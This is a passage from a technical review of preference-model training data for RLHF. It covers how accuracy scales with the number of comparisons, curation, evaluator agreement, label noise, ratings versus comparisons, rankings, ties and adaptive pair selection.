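Connectivity is more useful because it depends on the responses and features but not on the labels, so a developer can calculate it before paying any evaluators. The calculation compares the feature differences in the proposed pairs with those among responses from the current policy. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the combination of features that the proposed pairs cover worst. This would have exposed the problem in the example with correctness and length. However, the calculation can't detect a difference that the chosen features do not represent, and it can flag a combination of features that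 has no effect on quality.

The theory supports the common practice of collecting new comparisons on each new policy's responses. As training changes the policy, its responses vary in ways that the old pairs did not, and they become less connected to the old data.

Fresh labels are far more informative about accuracy than any of the bounds. If evaluators compare 1,000 new pairs of the policy's responses and the preference model predicts 75% of their choices, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumptions about smoothness, features or the Bradley–Terry model, but the pairs must be a random sample of the responses the developer plans to use the preference model on.

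## How does measured accuracy change as more comparisons are collected?

In published experiments, doubling the number of comparisons has typically raised held-out accuracy by one or two percentage points, and by almost five at most. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires doubling the data again. Accuracy also levels off below 100%, because evaluators disagree and no model can predict all of their labels.

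### Learning curves

*WebGPT* reported one of the early measurements in 2021, after training preference models on different shares of its dataset and testing them on separate comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy, while doubling the number of model parameters added about 0.4.

A year later, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for helpfulness:

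$$\text{accuracy in \%} \approx 72 + 1.5 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.7 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they use natural logarithms, for example when they write that log(64) is about 4.2. On that reading, doubling $D$ adds $1.5 \times 0.693$, or about 1.0 point, and a tenfold increase adds about 3.5 points. In base 10, the gains would be only 0.45 and 1.5 points.

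With $10^{11}$ parameters and 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of 72%. Reaching 75% would take about 590,000 comparisons, and reaching 80% about 17 million. Both counts are far outside the range of the data, since the team had fewer than 100,000 helpfulness comparisons when it fitted the formula.

The formula did not hold for other data. Accuracy rose less regularly when Bai and colleagues mixed in comparisons about harmful responses. On Stiennon's comparisons of summaries, the curves changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries.

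Shen and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved with each doubling of the number of comparisons, using four public datasets and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gain varied by dataset and was smaller for larger models.

| Work | Comparisons | Gain per doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | Long answers with references, up to about 16,000 | 1.8 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries, up to about 65,000 | 1.1 |
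| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness in chat, up to about 90,000 | 1.0 |
| Shen and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with the largest gain | 2.4 to 4.7, depending on the model |

The number of comparisons only roughly predicts how accurate a model trained on them will be. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), the chosen response in each pair was the best of several a language model generated. Training on 2,048 pairs whose chosen response was the best of 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs whose chosen response was the better of two.

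Extra comparisons may improve the policy even less than they improve accuracy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gain in true score from optimising a policy against a preference model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Dataset size and curation

These learning curves come from models tested on the same kind of comparisons they were trained on, and the gains are much less reliable when the test is different. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. For most datasets and tasks, training on more comparisons didn't improve the score, and sometimes lowered it. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback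 gave the best scores on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of dataset size against data quality. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them.

1. People checked the labels of a small set of pairs. They followed written guidelines and could use search engines, run code or consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.
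2. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples.
3. The team trained a preference model on the new labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each mistake, it picked up to eight similar pairs to label in the next round. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.
4. The best preference model then screened the rest of the public data. If it disagreed with a pair's label, language models judged the pair again. To stay in the dataset, a label also had to agree with a second preference model, trained only on human-checked pairs.

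In an experiment on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while adding curated pairs steadily improved it. With about 290,000 curated pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

Most of the gain came from human checking. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

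The team also trained a version of its 8-billion-parameter model on the 26 million curated pairs plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed. This version averaged 88.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 85.8% after training on the curated pairs alone. Reversing random labels would only produce more random labels, which wouldn't raise the score, so many of the rejected labels were probably wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

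This is consistent with the earlier learning curves. Bai's team added comparisons from one pool of crowdworkers and tested on other comparisons from the same pool. Liu's team added pairs from many sources, which reflected different ideas of a good response, and tested on benchmarks from elsewhere. Language models had labelled many of the unchecked pairs. Screening can also remove valid labels from people with unusual preferences, since a preference model can't distinguish these from mistakes.

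### Scores on public benchmarks

The table compares Liu's 8-billion-parameter model with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the earlier open model with the highest average. The scores date from July 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | INF-ORM (70B) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Picking the best of several responses | 76.5% | 84.1% |
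| PPE Preference | Real human preferences | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE Correctness | Telling right answers from wrong ones | 64.4% | 83.4% |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 70.5% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench | Judging content despite differences in style | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | Hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 70.2% | 80.0% |

A high score on one benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. INF-ORM's scores ranged from 95% on RewardBench to 64% on real human preferences. Across the open models Liu and colleagues examined, scores on other benchmarks did not consistently improve as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to more than 90%.

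The averages also obscure weaknesses on harder pairs. On RM-Bench, INF-ORM scored 92% on the easiest pairs but only 54%, close to guessing, on those where differences in style were most misleading. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97% and 87% on the same two groups.

### How often evaluators agree

Two people who judge the same pair often choose different responses. The figures below for Stiennon's and Ouyang's projects are as cited by Shen and colleagues.

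| Work | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People checking the collected labels on summaries | 76% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Different labellers, on general instructions | 73% |
| *WebGPT* | Different labellers, on answers with references | 73% |
| *WebGPT* | Researchers and labellers, on the same kind of answers | 74% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers, on chat responses | 63% |

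For *WebGPT*, the researchers completed about 100 tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to every labeller. If one person declared a tie and another chose a side, the researchers counted this as half an agreement. Labellers spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could mark which claims in an answer had support, but they still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

Bai's figure comes from about 320 test pairs. The team suspected that these pairs were unusually hard, because its preference model was several points less accurate on them than on the whole test set. The preference model also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. The crowdworkers may have had consistent preferences that the researchers did not share, or the researchers may have made random errors.

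These agreement rates are not directly comparable because they depend heavily on how similar the responses are and how each project treats ties. Guessing gives 50% agreement.

### How noisy labels limit measured accuracy

Suppose a model picks the better response with probability $a$, and a share $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

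$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If the model is right 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is $0.72 + 0.02$, or 74%. A perfect model would score only 80%. At this error rate, measured accuracy rises by only 0.6 points for each point of real improvement, so the gain of 1.0 point per doubling in Bai's formula would correspond to a real gain of about 1.7 points.

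The error rate is usually unknown, but the agreement rate between labellers bounds the highest possible score. If every label has the same independent chance $e$ of being wrong, two labellers agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. An agreement rate of 73% then means $e$ is about 16%, so a perfect model would score about 84%.

Errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. At the other extreme, labellers might all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the remaining 54%. The agreement rate would again be 73%, since they would agree on half of the random choices, but no model could score above 73%. If labellers judge independently and come from the same population, the highest possible score is always between this 73% and the value for evenly spread errors.

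Accuracy on Anthropic's data has stayed close to 72%. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) reports HH-RLHF test accuracy of 58.9% for a model with 410 million parameters, 71.7% for one with 7 billion and 72.0% for one with 13 billion. The small difference between the two larger models could equally well reflect a limit set by the labels or slow improvement with model size, since Bai's formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points for that increase in size.

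### Random errors and differences of taste

Random errors in the training labels slow learning, but they don't change which response wins more often as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 30% of their labels are flipped at random, A still wins 66% of the time. The flips reduce A's lead over an even split from 40 points to 16. Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the lead by $1-2e$, so for close contests a developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons to detect the same preference. This is 2.8 times as many with 20% of labels flipped, 6.3 times with 30% and 25 times with 40%.

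Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets and found that their models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They describe this as fairly robust, which is somewhat generous because random guessing is already 50% accurate. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55% if it kept 79% of that, losing most of its advantage over guessing.

Differences of taste also limit measured accuracy. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to a certain kind of question and 40% prefer detailed ones. With enough comparisons, the model learns to predict that the short answer will win 60% of the time. It then picks the short answer every time and matches 60% of the labels. A million more comparisons would make the 60% estimate more precise, but would not raise the model's accuracy or determine which group it should follow.

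One label per pair is not enough to distinguish this situation from one in which everybody prefers short answers but makes a mistake 40% of the time. Asking the same people again would help, because people with settled tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while people making random mistakes would often change them.

Some errors are systematic mistakes rather than random noise or differences in taste. If most labellers mistake copied sentences for accuracy, as some of Ziegler's did, collecting more labels from them will make the model more confident in the same mistake.

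### Repeated labels or new pairs

Suppose a developer can buy 30,000 labels, each with a 20% chance of a random error. They could label 30,000 pairs once, or label 10,000 pairs three times and use the majority vote. Voting reduces the error rate to 10.4%, so by the $(1-2e)^2$ measure, each majority vote is worth 0.63 of a perfect label. A single label is worth 0.36, so three single labels on different pairs are worth 1.08. Labeling more pairs therefore provides about 1.7 times as much information as voting, and it also covers more prompts and kinds of response.

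In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report similar results on mathematics problems. They trained scoring models on up to 11,000 questions, varying either the number of questions or the number of solutions to each, and then had each model choose the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. For a training set of a given size, more questions always gave better results than more solutions per question.

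This evidence is indirect because Hou and colleagues labelled each solution as correct or incorrect instead of comparing pairs, and did not label any solution more than once. Such labels also contain few errors, so the experiment could not show how much repeated labelling helps when labels are noisy.

Repeated labels are still necessary on a sample of pairs, since without them a developer can't measure agreement or estimate the highest possible score.

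Another option is to spend more effort on each label. Liu's team had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs in different ways. The starting preference model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other tools and the full checking procedure | 74.2 |

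Models trained on the three sets before checking differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from simple checking could be due to chance. The full procedure's gain of 3.2 points is much larger than this difference. It is also about what Bai's formula predicts from eight or nine times as many comparisons, although the two results come from different tests.

### Where held-out accuracy misleads

Developers usually set aside a random part of their comparisons for testing. The same people therefore label both the training and test data, and there are often very few of them. For example, five contractors supplied about half of the data for *WebGPT*. If the labelers share a bias, a model that learns it will score higher on the test even though its judgements are worse.

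A model's accuracy on one kind of comparison can also be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Bai's team found that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Models trained on both kinds of data did well on both.

The preference models also performed well on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, scoring 86%, but they made a few confident mistakes. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and people wrote two responses. In one response, the writer admitted not knowing. The other was a long explanation with wrong figures for the electoral college, and the models strongly preferred it. The models had learned only from text written by language models.

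Accuracy tends to be lowest on the pairs that matter most for improving a policy. Bai's team found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both responses scored above a high threshold, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. Good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset had fewer of them, and their scores were closer together. A policy produces more of these responses as it trains, so average accuracy on the original test set overstates how well the preference model will judge them.

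Measured accuracy also depends on which pairs developers test on. Bai's team left out pairs that evaluators found nearly equal, which removes many of the hardest cases and makes the model look more accurate.

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, not on the size of the difference. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. Shen and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes for models trained on UltraFeedback. Flipping 30% of the training labels made the models less accurate but also less confident, which reduced this gap from 0.18 to 0.09.

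## Do pairwise comparisons teach more than ratings or longer rankings?

Evaluators can also rate each response on a numerical scale or rank several responses. People tend to be somewhat more consistent when they compare than when they rate, but preference models trained on good ratings have been about as accurate as models trained on comparisons of the same responses. A ranking gives more information than a single comparison for each response an evaluator reads, but less than separate comparisons of every pair in the ranking would.

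### The arguments on each side

Supporters of comparisons say that people find it easier to choose the better of two poems than to give one poem a 6 out of 10. Evaluators also don't have to agree on what a 6 means. A lenient evaluator who adds two points to everything distorts an average rating, but her leniency cancels out when she compares two poems.

However, a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits and a rating from 0 to 100 up to 6.7. Checking which of two ratings is higher also turns them into a comparison, but a comparison can't be turned back into ratings. This suggests that ratings contain at least as much information as comparisons, provided people make the same errors when they rate as when they compare.

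Another objection is that a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of one model that avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that has slightly better style on two. Counting wins favours the second model. The paper proves that no algorithm using only comparison labels can always find the model a developer would prefer. Two developers might agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. They would supply identical labels, so the algorithm would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

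The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap in quality between two responses from how consistently people choose one over the other. But people might reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake as consistently as one with dangerous medical advice, and the model would then treat the two gaps as equal.

### When comparing beats scoring in theory

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) models both ratings and comparisons. A rating of item $j$ is its true quality $w_j$ plus a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Comparisons follow Thurstone's model, which adds a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ to the difference $w_i - w_j$.

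Suppose evaluators supply $n$ labels on $d$ items, spread evenly over the items or over all pairs, and $n$ is large. The average squared error per item, for the best method in the worst case, is then

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \text{ for ratings, and between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ for comparisons.}$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, and all true qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so which method the bounds favor doesn't depend on the number of items or, as long as it is large, the number of labels. The bounds guarantee that comparisons have the smaller error if $\sigma_c^2 > 5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2$, and that ratings do if $\sigma_c^2 < 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2$.

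These conditions don't settle which format is better for a wide range of $\sigma_c$. If $B$ and $\sigma_o$ are both 1, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only when $\sigma_c$ is above about 100, and ratings only when it is below about 0.004. Shah's team therefore recommends a small pilot study with known answers to measure the noise in each format.

A large-sample calculation for a long list of nearly equal items gives a more useful threshold. Comparing all pairs gives a squared error of about $\tfrac{\pi}{4}\,d\sigma_o^2/n$, so comparisons are more accurate than ratings if $\sigma_o$ is less than about 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. If people compared two items by privately rating each one, with independent errors, $\sigma_o$ would be 1.41 times $\sigma_c$, and comparisons would have a 57% larger squared error than ratings.

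Comparisons do better than ratings, however, if differences in leniency between evaluators add more than 57% to the variance of a rating, unless the developer can correct for each evaluator's average. A wide spread of quality favours ratings, because when one response is much better than the other, the outcome of a comparison is predictable and adds little information.

### Seven experiments with crowdworkers

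Shah's team gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, randomly assigning each worker to give numbers or make comparisons. It then converted the numbers into comparisons. For the first five tasks in the table, the error is the share of wrong answers. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the figures for those tasks show how often workers disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error in converted numbers | Median time comparing | Median time giving numbers |
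|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

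Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, so people don't seem to compare two items by first rating each one. The total times overstate how much faster comparing was, because the people who compared gave fewer answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses the data, reports 500 comparisons from the 100 workers on the tagline task, or five per worker for ten taglines. A tagline comparison therefore took about 50 seconds, and a single rating about 34. In the spelling task, a comparison was still much faster than a count of the mistakes.

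Lower error per answer did not always give better estimates. The team repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numbers. For spelling mistakes, the two errors were almost the same (0.358 and 0.350). Comparisons gave a more accurate order in all three tasks the team tested this way.

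### Tests on language-model responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise comparisons for the same responses. The two formats gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs judged by people. In most of these, one format gave a tie and the other did not. The formats favoured opposite responses in only 14% of pairs.

Bansal's team also trained preference models on labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. Human evaluators compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model.

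| How people judged the results | Gain in win rate, trained on ratings | Gain in win rate, trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The comparison-trained model was clearly ahead only when people judged by comparing responses. Comparisons also cost more. The team paid $150 for 24,600 AI ratings and $600 for 46,500 AI comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders. At those prices, rating five responses costs about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs costs about 13 cents.

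Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran a closer test at Nvidia. Annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale, then said which they preferred and how strongly. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, though rating first may have influenced the choice. When the helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators had a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

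A 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% on RewardBench after training to predict helpfulness ratings, and 91.5% after training on comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the comparison score to 92.7%, and training on ratings and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7%. Wang's team concludes that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels.

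Evidence is mixed on whether people agree more when they compare responses than when they rate them. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.878 after the team removed outlying labels and pairs with no clear winner, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. But dropping the hardest pairs would raise agreement in any format, so the higher figure doesn't show that comparing improves agreement.

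In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge the same translations by marking errors in one translation at a time, choosing the better of two, and marking errors in two side by side. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the translators' agreement on which translation was better was 0.218, 0.238 and 0.251 respectively for Chinese to English, and 0.235, 0.240 and 0.359 for English to German. Choosing the better of two cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

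The gap was larger for art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between their rankings was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from ratings. The experts made about twelve comparisons for every rating, but Zhao's team reports that the advantage remained when both formats had equal numbers of judgements. Ratings were still useful for putting different categories of painting on one scale, which comparisons within each category cannot do.

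Adding absolute labels to comparisons has had little effect on accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes models also trained on labels of good, normal or bad for each response. Across four model sizes, the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. They may still help a developer who needs to know whether the best response is actually good.

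### Rankings of several responses

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the evaluator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each response's chance of being picked is its strength $e^{s_i}$ divided by the total strength of the remaining responses. For a ranking of $K$ responses from first to last,

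$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\dots+e^{s_K}}.$$

If four responses have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, the chance of that exact order is $\tfrac{4}{10}\times\tfrac{3}{6}\times\tfrac{2}{3}$, or 13%.

A ranking of four responses contains $4\times 3/2 = 6$ pairs, but they are not six independent labels. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible rankings. All six pairs also come from the same labeller, who may get them all wrong by misunderstanding the prompt.

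The Fisher information shows how much a ranking is worth. If the responses are equally good and the Plackett–Luce model holds, one ranking is worth

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3} - \dots - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. Splitting the ranking into pairs and using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gives slightly less.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth of full ranking | Worth when split into pairs | Worth of choosing only the best |
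|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

The number of pairs in a ranking of $K$ items grows with the square of $K$, but the information grows roughly in proportion to $K$. Splitting a ranking of four into pairs loses about 6% of its information, but treating those pairs as independent makes the standard errors about 23% too small. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for linear scores, fitting to the pairs and fitting to the full ranking both converge to the true weights, and that using the full ranking is more efficient in large samples.

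Rankings still yield more information per response read. An evaluator who ranks four responses provides the equivalent of 0.96 comparisons per response, compared with 0.5 for a single pair, assuming she ranks four as carefully as she compares two. But all of that information concerns one prompt, whereas separate comparisons could cover several.

The model also assumes that adding a response doesn't change the others' relative chances of being ranked first, a condition called Luce's choice axiom. Fang and colleagues note that critics find it too restrictive. Suppose evaluators are equally likely to prefer a short answer or a detailed one. If a near-copy of the detailed answer is added, the model predicts that the short answer will come first a third of the time. In practice, the two detailed answers might divide the first-place rankings that one of them would have received alone, and the short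 answer would still come first about half the time. Responses sampled from one policy are often this similar.

### Ties

Two standard models treat a tie as a separate outcome. Davidson's model (1970) gives the three outcomes the following proportions, where $\gamma_i$ is the strength of item $i$ and a larger $\nu$ makes ties more common:

$$i \text{ wins} : j \text{ wins} : \text{tie} \;=\; \gamma_i : \gamma_j : \nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}.$$

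In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), evaluators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold $t$. The chance that $i$ wins is $\sigma(s_i - s_j - t)$, the chance that $j$ wins is $\sigma(s_j - s_i - t)$, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

Suppose A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. The estimated score difference depends on how the developer handles the ties.

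| Treatment of ties | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 0.69 |
| Count half a win for each side | 0.41 |
| Davidson model | 0.69 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 0.49 |

If Davidson's model is right, discarding ties loses data but doesn't change what is being estimated, because the odds of $i$ beating $j$ among the remaining comparisons are still $\gamma_i$ to $\gamma_j$. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps between items. With $t = 0.69$, a true difference of 1 appears as 1.31. The better item still wins more often, but the gap between A and C no longer exactly equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

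The effect can be large when most labels are ties. If A wins 7 comparisons, B wins 3 and 90 are ties, discarding the ties gives a difference of 0.85, the same as if A had won 70 and B 30. Counting each tie as half a win for both A and B gives 0.08.

Developers often discard many pairs in which neither response is clearly preferred. Bansal's team dropped all ties before training, which removed 47% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons. Wang's team did not allow ties, but it excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. A model trained on the remaining pairs has few examples of responses that should score about the same.

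This may matter most for open-ended prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that annotators may prefer different answers to such prompts even when the answers' average ratings are similar. Preference models' scores matched human ratings less well on these answers. The models had a similar weakness on answers that annotators disagreed about. The paper hypothesizes that this second weakness arises because the models train mainly on examples with high agreement.

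### Strength of preference

The Rao–Kupper model extends naturally to graded labels by adding a higher threshold for "much better". Developers of preference models more often change the loss. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, ordinary or strong preference, Wang's team tested

$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)}_{\text{margin loss}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{-m\log\sigma(\Delta)}_{\text{weighted loss}}.$$

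The margin loss pushes the scores further apart for strong preferences. The weighted loss has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the data.

| Loss | RewardBench, comparisons only | RewardBench, after training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weighted | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The weighted loss did best, but its benefit did not clearly carry over to policies. Policies trained with the three losses using direct preference optimisation all scored between 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena Hard, a benchmark of chat responses.

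Weighting also changes what the scores mean. Suppose 60% of evaluators slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The ordinary loss gives A the higher score. If strong preferences have three times the weight of slight ones, the weighted totals are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so B's score ends up 0.69 higher, however many labels the developer collects.

People may be more likely to repeat their strong preferences than their slight ones, which is one reason to trust the strong ones more. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side for 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

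Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The labellers said this took 6–10% longer than only choosing a response. In a small test, labellers also compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

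The evidence from full training runs is weaker. With simulated labels, training on amounts gave a 50% higher average true score than training on choices, but the labels were exact score differences with no human error. With the real labels, both methods identified the preferred response in only 51–52% of held-out pairs, barely better than guessing. The model trained on amounts won 5.9% of its Arena-Hard contests against GPT-4, and the one trained on choices won 3.8%.

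## Which pairs of responses should be compared?

It takes many labels to determine which of two responses is better when they are close in quality, but only a few when they are far apart, after which more labels add almost nothing.

When each item has its own free score, a label provides the most information about the score difference if the two scores are equal. This changes when a model computes scores from shared features. Suppose the score is one feature multiplied by an unknown weight $w$, and two responses differ by $z$ in that feature. One label then provides $z^2\,p(1-p)$ of information about $w$, where $p = \sigma(wz)$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is larger for close pairs, but $z^2$ is larger for distant ones.

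| How often the better response wins | Information about the weight, compared with the best pair |
|---|---|
| 60% | 9% |
| 75% | 52% |
| 92% | 100% |
| 99% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 11% |

The most useful pair here is one in which the better response wins about 92% of the time. Pairs of responses very far apart in quality are less useful than the table shows if evaluators also make careless mistakes on easy choices.

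### Adaptive ranking of a fixed list

In an adaptive design, the results so far determine the next comparison. Computer scientists study this as the dueling bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In an ordinary bandit problem, a player learns about a machine's payouts only by playing it. In the dueling version, the player picks two machines at a time and sees only which one did better. The goal is usually to find the best machine, or to avoid playing bad ones too often.

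Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, consider the broader goal of splitting a list into groups, such as the best $k$ items and the rest. They order items by their chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. This order matches the order of the scores when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but the method does not require that model. Their algorithm for finding the best $k$ of $n$ items works as follows.

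1. Compare every undecided item with an opponent drawn at random from all the other items, including those already decided.
2. Update each undecided item's share of wins.
3. Calculate a safety margin of $4\sqrt{\log(125\,n\log(1.12\,t)/\delta)/t}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer.
4. Accept an item if its share of wins is higher than that of the item in place $k+1$ by more than the safety margin. Reject it if its share is lower than that of the item in place $k$ by more than the safety margin.
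5. Remove the decided items, reduce $k$ by the number accepted, and repeat until every item is decided.

Suppose a developer wants the best two of four chatbots that win 75%, 55%, 45% and 25% of their comparisons. Once the safety margin has shrunk to 20 points, the algorithm accepts the first chatbot, because it is 30 points above the third, and rejects the last, because it is 30 points below the second. All further rounds go to the middle two, the only ones still in doubt.

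The safety margin is very conservative. With ten items and a 10% acceptable chance of error, the margin takes about 4,600 rounds to shrink to 20 points. In simulations, Heckel and colleagues met the same error target with narrower margins and fewer comparisons.

How much adaptive choice saves depends on how the items are spread. It compares each item only often enough to determine its group, whereas a non-adaptive method must compare every item as often as the ones closest to the boundary between the groups. If the items' chances of beating a random opponent are evenly spaced, the theory implies that adaptive choice needs about 3.4 times fewer comparisons to find the top half of ten items and about 31 times fewer for 100 items, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the top items are all tied with each other and so are the rest, there is no comparable saving because every item is equally hard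 to place.

#### Why assuming Bradley–Terry saves little

Heckel and colleagues proved that knowing the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of labels an algorithm needs by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that all win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The same holds for Thurstone's model. An intuitive reason is that if every item wins between 25% and 75% of its comparisons with any other, the information in each label is between 0.19 and 0.25, so no choice of opponent is much more informative than a random one.

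The assumption does help when outcomes are nearly certain. Finding the best item then amounts to ordinary sorting, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, while Heckel's algorithm takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$.

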